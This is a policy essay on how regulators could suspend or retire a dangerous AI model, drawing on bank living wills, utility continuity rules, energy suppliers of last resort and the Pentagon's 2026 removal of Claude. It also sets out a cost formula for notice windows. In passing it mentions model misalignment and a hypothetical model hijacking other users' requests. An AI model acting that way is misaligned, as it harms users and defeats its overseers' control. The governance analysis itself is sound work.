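| Hold funds | Pay to keep the model running | Pay for customers' switching costs and losses |
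| Stop cancellations | Keep hosts and suppliers working | Keep customers' data and the developer's safe models available |
| Transfer | Give the model to another operator | Give the work to a substitute |
| Wind down the rest | Sell or close what remains | Disable the copies and secure one for investigators |

An AI developer could write most of the plan for its own failure, but much of the information needed to plan for suspending a dangerous model is held by its customers. For example, OpenAI cannot say how a school district would teach fractions without Khanmigo, a tutor built on OpenAI's models.

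Besides paying bills, the funds could compensate customers for disruption. In the earlier example, removing a two-year-old model would prevent 60 units of harm but cause 200 units of disruption. If the developer had to compensate customers for 150 of those, only 50 would remain. The regulator in that example ignores the developer's losses, so it would weigh 60 against 50 and revoke the model. The developer would also have a reason to help its customers prepare, since every customer that switched smoothly would save it money. This works only for losses that money can make good, and compensation would be little use to a patient who waited too long because a hospital's triage software had stopped.

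*Frontier AI Lab Misalignment Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI labs hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned, meaning that the models pursue aims their developers did not intend. This might make the labs more careful, but it would make a dangerous model easier to remove only if customers could draw on the money. There is also no agreed way to measure the risk, and capital cannot repair a model the way it can repair a bank, as in the bail-in.

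AI regulators can usually discuss and rehearse a model's withdrawal in public, an advantage that bank regulators lack. A rumour that a bank may close can cause the run that closes it, so the authorities have to prepare quietly and act over a weekend. By contrast, rumours of a model's withdrawal encourage customers to find alternatives, and each customer that leaves reduces the eventual disruption. Customers might still compete for scarce computing capacity elsewhere, and a warning would be unwise if it let attackers hurry to use the model first.

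### Which companies would need a plan

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, comes closest to proposing living wills for AI. The paper adapts six parts of banking regulation, including living wills, which become "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans". Developers would commit in advance to ways of safely interrupting or retiring dangerous models, which should expose hidden dependencies before a crisis. Mehta points out that an earlier Anthropic safety policy contained commitments to pause or halt, which the 2026 version replaced with roadmaps and risk reports.

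Mehta says little about what a shutdown plan would contain. The proposal also covers only the models that developers use inside their own companies, so it leaves out downstream businesses, although Mehta sees public releases as a natural second phase.

The strictest rules would apply to "Systemically Important AI Institutions", companies whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences for others. Mehta suggests scoring each model m by its "effective compute-at-risk":

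ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, and R is its reach, the share of downstream systems and users it could affect if it were misaligned. Both A and R range from 0 to 1. A powerful model in a sealed laboratory would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models.

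This score estimates how far a bad model could spread harm, not how much its users depend on it. A popular holiday planner could score higher than a model that sorts emergency patients in ten hospitals. A regulator deciding who needs a resolution plan would do better to add up losses like those of the translation agency and the insurer, or to collect each firm's own classification under Shelby's tiers.

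The EU's "systemic risk" label has a similar limitation. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains, the AI Act bases this label mainly on capability, and it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also consider how many businesses use a model, but that measures reach rather than dependence. A less capable model might never qualify, even if a whole industry relied on it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that obligations should grow with a company's systemic importance, so that AI companies do not become too big to fail. It also suggests that governments should help new competitors, which would reduce dependence directly.

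Designating individual companies invites lawsuits. The last non-bank that the US Financial Stability Oversight Council designated as systemically important was the insurer MetLife, in December 2014. MetLife sued and won in 2016, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) report that in March 2026 the council proposed returning to its 2019 guidance, which prioritizes addressing risky activities across a sector over designating single companies. A comparable AI rule might require a plan from anyone who supplies a model for emergency medicine, whatever the supplier's size. A British law closer to this purpose lets the Treasury designate outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

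Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but there is no equivalent record of a model's capabilities. AI changes within weeks or months, faster than the credit cycles that bank supervisors are used to, and no central bank can undo the damage once a misaligned system has spread. The scores could therefore give false assurance. Mehta also worries that officials might use the system to punish companies that had fallen out of political favour, and proposes court review and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. These safeguards would also help deterrence by keeping penalties tied to what developers do.

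### Approving and rehearsing a plan

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly review American banks' living wills. A model's plan would need two kinds of approver. The authority that can suspend the model, such as the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, would check whether the developer could find and disable every copy. Health, financial and other sector regulators would check whether customers could cope without it. If a plan was inadequate, the authority could stop the developer from taking on new customers until the plan improved, much as the bank agencies restricted Wells Fargo's expansion. That threat would be credible because existing users would keep their service, and the restriction would stop dependence from growing while the developer fixed the plan.

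A developer has reason to understate the disruption when it wants its plan approved and to overstate it when it faces revocation. With a plan on file, the regulator could at least ask why a switch that was supposed to take two days now takes two months. Banks also skew their estimates. Mehta describes how international rules responded by preventing a bank from counting its risk-weighted assets at less than 72.5% of the standard calculation, even if its own figure is lower. An AI regulator could similarly assume a minimum switching time for each kind of work unless a test showed that the customer could switch faster.

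Mehta proposes exercises that measure how quickly officials sort reports of danger and how widely the fixes are adopted. For a model in public use, customers would have to take part. A hospital could switch the model off for an hour at a quiet time, with staff ready to restore it, and later for a whole day. Developers also retire old models regularly, which gives regulators the low-stakes practice that Zhang recommends for banks. If a hospital takes nine days to move its triage software when an old version retires, the regulator can learn, without revoking anything, that an emergency plan allowing two days is wrong.

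## Utility rules on continuity of service

Companies that supply electricity, gas or telephone lines usually have a continuity duty, which is a legal duty to keep a service running or to get approval before ending it. Customers can't do without these services for long, and often only one company has a wire or pipe to their house. A telephone company deciding whether to close a rural line will consider the money it would save but may ignore the harm to a patient who could no longer call an ambulance, so it must ask a regulator, who should consider both.

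Similar rules could help with AI models because they make companies and officials plan for the loss of a service. They could also do harm, because they are meant to keep services running, while a regulator that revokes a model is trying to stop a service.

### Approval before exit

Section 214 of the US Communications Act (*Extension of lines or discontinuance of service* in the U.S. Code) forbids a telephone company to "discontinue, reduce, or impair" service to a community without a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC must find that the change will harm neither "the present nor future public convenience and necessity". State governors and the Secretary of Defense have a right to be heard, and the FCC can attach conditions. If a company cuts service without approval, a court can stop it at the request of the government, an affected state or "any party in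 interest".

Section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act applies a similar rule to gas companies that want to abandon a facility or service. According to the text quoted in a U.S. Supreme Court opinion, the regulator must find either that the gas supply has run too low to justify continuing or that public convenience or necessity permits the abandonment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Abandonment* (2026) approves some routine closures in advance, so companies don't have to apply for those.

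The "public convenience and necessity" standard leaves it largely unclear what a company has to prove, so in 2016 the FCC defined an adequate replacement for old copper-line telephone service. A company could get fast approval to replace the old service if the new one was of similar quality, handled emergency calls and worked with important equipment. The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) reports that the first application under this test came nearly eight years later, after the applicant had spent months on performance tests. Companies used a simpler 2018 test only eight times in almost seven years.

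In March 2026 the FCC replaced both tests with a list of acceptable substitutes, including mobile and internet-based telephone services. A company certifies that at least one is available throughout the affected area, and approval is automatic after 31 days unless the FCC objects. The old rules had been expensive. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, says one company reported spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a shrinking number of customers.

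An AI version of section 214 would matter when a developer wanted to retire a harmless model that hospitals still used. The developer would have to show that the hospitals had a replacement available, while routine version changes could be approved in advance, as minor gas closures are. The FCC's experience suggests keeping the test simple. If a developer had to prove that a new model equaled the old one in every respect, it might keep the old one running for years on servers that could run a better model.

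However, a simple test protects customers less. Consumer advocates and a telephone workers' union told the FCC that its new list would leave people with worse connections. The FCC replied that alarms and medical monitors that work over the internet are widely available. That is true, but it doesn't much help a customer who has to buy a new device.

### When an energy supplier fails

Households in Great Britain can choose between companies that buy gas and electricity wholesale and resell them. When one of these companies fails, the regulator, Ofgem, normally revokes its licence and directs another company, the supplier of last resort, to take on its customers. Supply continues because the same power stations and wires are still in use. Ofgem can therefore revoke a licence without cutting off thousands of homes.

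The hardest test of this system came in 2021, when the wholesale price of gas rose nearly six-fold between February and December. The National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* reports that 29 suppliers failed from July 2021 and that 2.4 million customers moved to a supplier of last resort. It cites Ofgem's estimate that this cost £2.7 billion, including the failed companies' missed payments towards renewable energy. That is about £94 for each customer in the country, or more than £1,100 for each customer who moved.

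Citizens Advice's *Market Meltdown* estimates that the people who moved paid an average of £30 a month more, and describes billing delays and lost protections for people in debt. The cost of the failures was also added to everyone's energy bills. Ofgem, the regulator, was partly to blame. Its approach to licensing had increased both the risk and the cost of failure, according to the National Audit Office. BBC's *Ofgem blamed as supplier failures lead to higher energy bills* explains that Ofgem had set a "low bar" for new companies to encourage competition.

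Bulb, which had more than 1.5 million customers, was too big for this process. Any company that took them all on would have had to buy their energy at crisis prices. Instead, the government put Bulb into special administration, in which an administrator runs the company with public money until it can be rescued or sold. This arrangement is similar to a bridge bank. Nobody had used it for an energy supplier before. A rival, Octopus Energy, agreed to buy Bulb nearly a year later.

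Early estimates of the cost of rescuing Bulb were as high as £6 billion, according to City AM's *Octopus to repay £3bn of Bulb nationalisation costs after supplier’s collapse*. By January 2023 the government had provided £3.02 billion, and the National Audit Office expected no final cost to taxpayers, partly because the government could charge any shortfall to energy customers (*Investigation into Bulb Energy*, 2023). Energy prices then fell, and Octopus repaid the support. *Octopus Energy to Repay £3bn Taxpayer Support for Bulb Rescue* puts the net cost at about £6.1 million. Sky News' *Octopus Energy sparks £1.5bn profit for UK from Bulb rescue* (2024) reports a £1.5 billion profit but seems to leave out the cost of the administration, which was roughly £1.5 billion.

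Bulb's rescue needed billions of pounds quickly but cost very little in the end. If an AI developer with many hospital customers went bankrupt, the government might have to pay for its servers within days, long before anyone knew the final bill. But an administrator, like the operator of a bridge bank, could not make a dangerous model safer.

### A supplier of last resort for AI

A supplier of last resort could help when a dangerous model is suspended, provided it offered a different model. Ofgem can choose a new supplier after the old one fails because any of them can deliver the same electricity. An AI regulator would have to choose in advance, so that customers could test the replacement and its operator could set aside enough computing capacity. American telephone law also allows time to prepare. When a company gives up its duty to serve an area, section 214 requires the remaining companies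 to ensure that its customers keep their service. It gives those companies up to a year to buy or build what they need, which is too long for a hospital that has just lost its triage software.

There are several candidates for the job:

- **The same developer, with an older model.** Customers would have the least work to do, but the older model might share the fault, or the order might cover the developer's whole range.
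- **A rival developer.** It would probably have a model of similar ability, though it might not have spare servers.
- **A cloud company running an open model.** It would have the servers, but perhaps nobody who knew how the model behaved in a hospital.
- **A public body.** It could keep capacity in reserve for emergencies, but would have to pay for servers and staff that it rarely used.

A regulator might appoint two backup providers for each kind of critical work, in case a suspension order also covered the first. It would also have to settle who was liable for mistakes. A rival that had never agreed to sort emergency patients might reasonably refuse to start doing so overnight unless the government limited its liability.

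Under the British practice of charging everybody, customers could choose a cheap, weak supplier knowing that others would share the cost if it failed. An AI levy could avoid some of this by charging each developer for the standby capacity its own critical customers would need. The developer would pass the charge on to customers such as hospitals, which would then have a reason to prefer a model they could easily replace. Lowering the charge when customers passed a switching test would also reward developers for helping them prepare.

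The cost of standby capacity depends mainly on which uses qualify for it. Suppose again that a model's servers cost $5 million a day, and that critical uses account for 2% of its work (both figures are invented). Standby capacity for all uses would cost about $1.8 billion a year. Capacity for only the critical uses would cost $36.5 million a year, or less if the operator rented it out for work that could stop at short notice.

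Even such a small reserve might make revocation worthwhile. If hospitals and emergency services suffered 160 of the 200 units of disruption in the earlier example, and standby suppliers cut that to 15, total disruption would fall to 55, just below the 60 units of harm avoided. The regulator would revoke the model even though no one else had prepared.

A use should qualify for protection only if it is a critical function, as payments are for a bank. Telephone law suggests a way to keep the list of protected uses short. The FCC is willing to let copper lines disappear, but it repeatedly considers whether people can still reach 911, the emergency number. It protects the ability to call for help and is much less concerned with which technology carries the call. An AI rule could similarly protect the sorting of emergency patients without protecting any particular model, so triage nurses would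 count as a replacement if there were enough of them.

### Protection before disconnection

Other rules protect individual customers from losing their supply. Energy companies in Great Britain must warn customers before disconnecting them for debt, and in winter may not disconnect a pensioner who lives alone. Many US states restrict winter disconnections or delay them when a doctor certifies that someone in the house is seriously ill. According to the FCC's *Important Steps for Consumers and Companies When Service is Ending*, an American telephone company that wants to end a service must tell its customers no later than the day it applies to the FCC, which publishes notices inviting comments.

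These rules don't stop an engineer from cutting off the gas when there is a leak. The winter rule limits what a company may do about an unpaid bill, and a pensioner with a leaking pipe is safer without gas. AI rules could make the same distinction. A developer in a payment dispute with a hospital would have to give the hospital time to find another model, but could cut off access immediately if the model had become dangerous.

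Even a safety order might not have to apply to everyone at once. The FRONTIER Act would let an order cover only some users, so a regulator could cut off ordinary customers immediately and give hospitals two more days. The developer would need a reliable register of critical customers, like those that British energy companies keep of people who need extra help in a power cut. But giving hospitals extra time would be a mistake if attackers could break into hospital accounts, as in the airborne rabies scenario from O'Brien and colleagues.

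### Power plants that could not close

Customers' need for a service can also delay a closure that the owner wants. In much of the United States, the owner of a power plant must tell the regional grid operator before closing it. If the operator finds that the closure would cause shortages or overload its lines, it can offer a reliability-must-run contract, which pays the plant to stay open until the operator has found another solution. The owner of Brandon Shores, a coal plant near Baltimore, planned to close it in 2025. The grid needed new transmission lines first, so the plant is due to run until 2029 under such a contract.

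A government could similarly pay a developer to keep an old model running for a few hospitals that weren't ready to switch, which would be sensible if the model were harmless. But in electricity, such contracts give the plant owner a strong bargaining position, because it knows the grid operator has no alternative. A developer that expected a similar payment would have one more reason not to help its customers leave.

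Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act goes further, because it needs no agreement from the owner. The Secretary of Energy can order a plant to run after determining "that an emergency exists", as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* explains. Consumers Energy planned to close the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan at the end of May 2025, as part of a strategy to save its customers $600 million by 2040. Shortly before that date, the Secretary ordered the plant to stay available, and the Department of Energy has renewed the order every 90 days since. The department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) justifies this by citing a shortage of electricity and generating plants in parts of the Midwest.

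In September 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard called section 202(c) "a narrow, last-resort backstop" and reversing a carefully planned retirement "disruptive" (Daily Herald, 2026, *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open*). The court also warned that the department's broad idea of an emergency would threaten the stability of the energy market (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Joskow and Schmalensee had argued to the court that such orders disrupt existing arrangements for securing enough capacity (2025, *Brief of the Niskanen Center*).

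The department asked the full court to rehear the case and in November issued a seventh order, which runs until 12 February 2027. The owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). In May, the owner's lawyer had put the net cost at $43 million, Canary Media reports. Revenue from the plant's electricity probably explains much of the difference, but Michigan and other opponents of the orders estimate far higher costs.

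Bridge Michigan's *Defying court order, Trump admin again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (2026) places the Campbell orders among several measures to help the coal industry, and the plant's owner had prepared for the closure for years, so the case is not simply one of dependence. That makes it more worrying in one respect. Even if preparation removes the real need for a service, an official who wants the service to continue for other reasons can still claim that the need exists. One department might make such a claim for an AI model that another wanted to suspend, since American officials have already pursued opposing aims over Anthropic's models.

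Campbell also shows that a 90-day limit may do little to restrain a government. Final orders under the FRONTIER Act would have the same limit. If the Energy Department can find an emergency seven times in a row, the Commerce Department could probably keep a model suspended for years.

### Who should have the duty

Section 214 restricts telephone companies. It does not say that the government must keep every telephone company in business. This distinction would be easy to lose in an AI law. Consider three possible rules, with invented wording:

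| Rule | Effect on suspension |
|---|---|
| "No developer shall withdraw a model from a hospital without approval, unless an authority has ordered the withdrawal." | The developer cannot leave for commercial reasons, but the regulator can still act. |
| "No model shall be withdrawn from a hospital until the regulator certifies that patients will not be adversely affected." | The regulator cannot act where hospitals depend on the model most. |
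| "Every hospital shall be able to sort emergency patients for 30 days without any one model." | Suspension does less harm, so the regulator can act more easily. |

The rule in the middle row applies the FCC's test to the wrong party. Some patients would almost certainly be worse off without the model, so the regulator could not truthfully sign the certificate. This would be true even if the model threatened 500 units of harm and withdrawing it would cause only 200, because the rule covers only the harm from withdrawal. If the law also copied section 214's provision for "any party in interest", each hospital could ask a court to block the suspension.

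Without the words after the comma, even the first rule could help a developer fight a suspension order, because the developer could tell a court that obeying the order would break its continuity duty. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would already have to consider the harm to users and the public, and the developer could add that the legislature had called the service essential. The law should therefore state that a suspension order overrides the duty and that a developer that obeys one owes no penalty for the interruption.

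Developers would need an exception for emergencies they discover themselves. Section 214 has one, but the telephone company must ask the FCC for permission to use it. A developer whose model was hijacking other users' requests should be able to switch it off and report to the regulator afterwards. The regulator could prevent developers from inventing emergencies to drop unprofitable models by reviewing each case within a few days and making the developer restore the service if it found no danger.

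The main duty should probably fall on the hospital, as in the third rule. A hospital knows how it would manage without the model, and it can choose between another model, older software and more nurses. But many small hospitals would struggle to arrange a fallback alone. They would need the developer to tell them in advance which replacements it had tested, and a standby supplier with capacity for them.

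### Where the comparison with utilities is weak

A traditional utility accepts its duties in exchange for a protected territory and regulated prices that let it recover its costs. AI developers have neither, so a rule that made them run unprofitable models might lead them to raise prices or forbid medical use in their contracts. Telephone regulation supports this objection, because the FCC relaxed its exit rules partly on the ground that customers now have many alternatives. But Great Britain has an energy supplier of last resort, funded by a levy, even though its energy suppliers compete for customers. The objection is therefore much stronger against making developers seek approval to leave than against making the industry pay for standby capacity.

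Electricity is the same whoever sells it, so British households whose supplier failed did not have to test their appliances with the new one. Another AI model, however, may handle the same patient differently, so a regulator could not safely move a hospital to a new model overnight without earlier trials. This seriously limits the supplier of last resort as a precedent for AI. Telephone service is a better comparison, because a mobile phone is a different product from a copper line and some alarms work with only one of them. The FCC used to require proof that the new service worked with such equipment, and that stricter test might be justified for a few critical uses of AI.

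Most uses of AI are indeed not essential, which is a good reason to keep the duty narrow. If every customer qualified, a marketing agency that could switch models in an afternoon would have the same protection as a hospital, and the developer could present any suspension as a threat to essential services. A narrow duty would leave some people badly exposed, such as the owner of a small accounting firm who loses a model in the week that clients' tax returns are due. The firm might go out of business, but its clients could probably find another accountant or file late, so the regulator would have much less reason to leave a dangerous model running for the firm than for a hospital.

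## Deprecation windows and phased withdrawal

The small accounting firm would be much safer with a few weeks' warning. A deprecation window is the time between announcing a model's withdrawal and shutting it down. Customers can use that time to choose a substitute, test it and move their work across, but the model stays in use until then, along with whatever is wrong with it. A regulator has to decide how much warning is worth that risk. Developers make a similar commercial decision whenever they retire a model.

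### How developers retire models

Anthropic's published policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, promised the same notice in 2025 for finished models and 30 days for previews. It also kept a finished model available for at least a year after launch, and for another six months for customers already using it. Google typically kept a stable version of Gemini available for about a year but might withdraw a preview with two weeks' notice. OpenAI has set dates model by model, giving about six months' notice for its GPT-3 models in July 2023 and three months for a preview of GPT-4.5 in April 2025.

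Some removals were much faster. In March 2023 OpenAI told users of Codex, an early coding model, that it would shut the model down in three days, then kept it open for researchers after they protested. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT without warning, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. Businesses that used GPT-4o through the API never lost access during this change. Notice periods are company policies that a developer can change, and they did not delay the government's order against Fable 5.

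After receiving a retirement notice, a customer has to find every product that uses the old model, switch it to a new one, rerun its tests and rewrite any instructions that no longer work well. When OpenAI retired the GPT-3 models, customers with fine-tuned versions had to train replacements. OpenAI offered to pay for reprocessing documents that customers had indexed with its older models. Azure customers can let Microsoft upgrade them automatically. If they opt out and don't switch models themselves, their software stops working on the retirement date.

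A business that has used hosted models since 2023 has probably switched model versions several times. If a regulator revoked one version of a model with 60 days' notice, many customers would have to make a switch they already make every year or so. Sixty days would be much tighter if the order covered all of the developer's models, because customers would have to sign contracts with another company and learn how its models behave.

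### Notice periods in law

Several laws already set notice periods for businesses that depend on someone else's decision. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms, for example, a marketplace that stops serving a shop must give it at least 30 days' notice, with reasons. The notice period does not apply if another law requires the platform to act sooner, or if the shop has repeatedly broken the platform's terms. The regulation was not written for companies that rent out AI models, and the European Commission proposed repealing it in late 2025, but its exception for legal requirements is worth copying. It lets a business rely on its 30 days in a commercial dispute without letting it delay a regulator.

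The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires contracts for critical technology services to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves elsewhere. The Act doesn't set a number of days, which suits firms with very different switching times, such as the translation agency that needs 5 days and the insurer that needs 40. However, a supplier and a customer may well disagree about what counts as "adequate" when the customer has to switch.

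Under American employment law, large employers must usually give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. If the cause was unforeseeable, they may give less, but they must still give as much as they can and explain why the notice is short. An AI law could adopt the same compromise by setting a standard notice period and requiring the regulator to justify anything shorter.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

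The fullest test of a phased withdrawal so far is the Pentagon's removal of Claude, which began as a dispute over terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not let it use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When the deadline passed on 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months.

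Most civilian agencies began withdrawing right away. The agency that runs the government's shared AI platform suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the Treasury had removed them within a week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and by the following Monday it was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", a step that would come first in a planned withdrawal. These agencies may have been able to move fast because they relied on Claude less, though officials also had good reason not to be seen ignoring the president.

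The Pentagon relied on Claude more. Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to run on its classified networks (Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the military used it mainly to sift and summarize intelligence. The military kept using it after the order, including in the war with Iran that began the next day, as Fortune (2026) reported a week later. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the tools in use there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

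The deadline slipped twice, from 27 August (six months after the announcement) to 2 September and then to 29 September. A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo dropped the first memo's description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". This was probably because, a week before the second memo, the district court had blocked the original orders while leaving the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

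Much of the window had passed before some of the people who had to do the work heard about it. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, only on 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that learned of the deadline from this letter had only 54 days of the seven-month window left. Breaking Defense adds that even listing these uses was hard, because other companies' software depended on Claude in hidden ways. In March, the law firm Taft's bulletin *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) had advised contractors to begin by looking for such uses, including inside products they had bought from others.

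Some government users deliberately delayed replacing Claude. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, a Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were wondering whether to move fully to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

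### Was the window long enough?

Estimates of how long the switch would take varied widely. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude inside the military's networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. They were describing different parts of the job. Installing a model is quick, but security officials then have to approve it, and programmers have to rebuild whatever they had attached to the old one.

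On 10 September, 195 days after the order, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of the month, and the military's use of Claude had ended by early October. The longest estimates were therefore much too long in this case. A regulator should expect similar overestimates in other withdrawals, since the people who estimate switching times are often those who would rather not switch.

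Michael's account of the hardest part deserves more caution. Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. In March, one of Reuters' sources expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Both accounts could be true if the rebuilding went faster than expected, or if Palantir changed the model first and left some rebuilding for later. But Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in making the change look easy. He also didn't say what the 90% was a percentage of.

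His claim about quality also conflicts with other users' accounts. In March an IT contractor called Claude the best model and complained that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Rival models improved over the next six months, so a long window may have helped the Pentagon simply by letting it switch to a better replacement than was available in February. In September one official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which lacked agents and an API, so the remark is weak evidence that ChatGPT was a worse model.

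Nobody has measured all the disruption the transition caused. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Trade associations told the district court about cancelled contracts and disrupted workflows. There may also be mistakes that nobody has noticed. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's errors would keep looking for them while the new model made different ones.

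Even so, the Pentagon had advantages that most downstream businesses would lack. It is a huge customer that other developers wanted, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban. It could also speed up security approvals, because it controls them. A hospital that lost its triage software would have neither advantage. Claude also stayed on the market for other customers when the Pentagon left. DW reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said military contractors could still use Claude for unrelated work. If a regulator revoked Claude for everybody, all of its customers would be looking for computing capacity and engineers at once.

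We also learn little from the case about withdrawing a dangerous model. The district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Claude was no riskier than any other model. But in a separate challenge, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September, four days before the deadline (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority accepted the worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down mid-operation. Whatever officials thought of this danger, they were willing to keep using Claude in a war for months, whereas a regulator who believed that a model was helping people make weapons could not wait that long.

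### Calculating the best window

The tension between haste and danger can be put into a formula. Suppose that moving all of a model's customers costs 900/w if they have w days' notice, because hurried work costs more, and that each day the model stays in use causes h units of expected harm. All these figures are invented. The total cost of a window is:

C(w) = 900/w + hw

One more day of notice saves about 900/w² in migration costs and adds h in harm. The best window is the one at which these are equal, so 900/w² = h and:

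w = √(900/h)

| Harm per day (h) | Best window | Migration cost | Harm during the window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 9 | 10 days | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 100 | 3 days | 300 | 300 | 600 |

Because of the square root, a model that is nine times as dangerous should get a third of the notice, not a ninth. The regulator has some room for error, since a window twice or half as long as the best one results in only 25% more total harm. A window ten times too long results in about five times as much, so recognizing what sort of danger the model poses matters far more than choosing between 25 days and 30.

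The formula fails for very short windows because it implies that a shutdown without notice would have an infinite migration cost. Suppose instead that this cost can't exceed 200, the disruption from a sudden removal in the earlier example. An immediate stop then costs 200 in total, since it leaves no time for further harm. That is slightly worse than the 10-day window at h = 9, which costs 180, but far better than the 3-day window at h = 100, which would now cost 500 (200 for migration and 300 in harm). An immediate stop and the best window cost the same when h is about 11, where the best window is 9 days. Above that level, the regulator should stop the model at once. On these figures, a window shorter than 9 days is never the best choice, because it leaves people exposed to the danger without giving customers enough time to benefit from the notice.

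A window can also make revocation worthwhile when sudden removal would not be. In the earlier example, the regulator left a two-year-old model in place. If the model's 60 units of harm were spread evenly over a year, h would be about 0.16 and the best window would be 74 days. Customers would then bear about 12 units of migration cost, and the model would do 12 units of harm before it closed. Revocation would still prevent the other 48, so the regulator would revoke, and its threat to do so would be credible again.

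Giving notice works only when the harm is slow. If all 60 units of harm would occur in the first week, customers would lose about 129 with a week's notice, and none of the harm would be prevented. They would still lose 200 from an immediate stop. The regulator would again have no option that prevents more harm than it causes.

The real danger may also change during the window. It might rise if attackers hurried to use the model before it closed, or fall if the developer repaired the fault halfway through, in which case some customers would have moved unnecessarily. Preparation makes migration easier. If customers had already tested substitutes and the 900 fell to 100, the best window at h = 1 would shrink from 30 days to 10.

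### Matching the withdrawal to the danger

A law that gave every model the same notice would be too slow for some and needlessly harsh for others. Three levels would cover most cases:

| Type of problem | Example | First day | Final shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute danger | Users are getting working instructions for a biological weapon | Stop the model for everyone | Already done |
| Moderate danger | The model sometimes helps intruders find flaws in software | Switch off the risky features, limit use and admit no new customers | After days or weeks, in stages |
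| Breach of paperwork | The developer has filed a required report late | Fine the developer and set a date for correction | After months, if the breach continues |

The limits imposed on the first day are the most useful part of the middle row. If they reduced the daily harm from 9 to 1, the best window would lengthen from 10 days to 30, and the total loss would fall from 180 to 60. But a filter that blocks attacks also blocks some honest work, as users of Fable 5 found when it came back. The limits would still be worth imposing if customers lost less than 120 from this blocked work. Because people might find ways around the limits, the regulator would need to test them during the window and be ready to stop the model if the limits failed.

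A long notice period for paperwork violations gives the developer time to correct them. If a missing report adds only 0.1 units of expected harm a day, the formula gives 95 days' notice, and most developers would surely file the report by then. But some paperwork is evidence of safety. A regulator that has never seen the results of a model's weapons tests cannot assume that the danger is small just because the violation looks administrative. It should require those results within days and treat the model as moderately dangerous until they arrive.

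Developers would argue for the mildest level, and officials who feared blame might choose the harshest. The statute could require the regulator to publish the reasons for its choice, as far as security allowed. It could also let the regulator move a model to another level when the evidence changed. A suspension under the FRONTIER Act would require an "imminent catastrophic risk", so that power seems to fit only the top row and perhaps the worst cases in the middle row. American officials would need a different power for lesser dangers.

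### Exemptions for critical users

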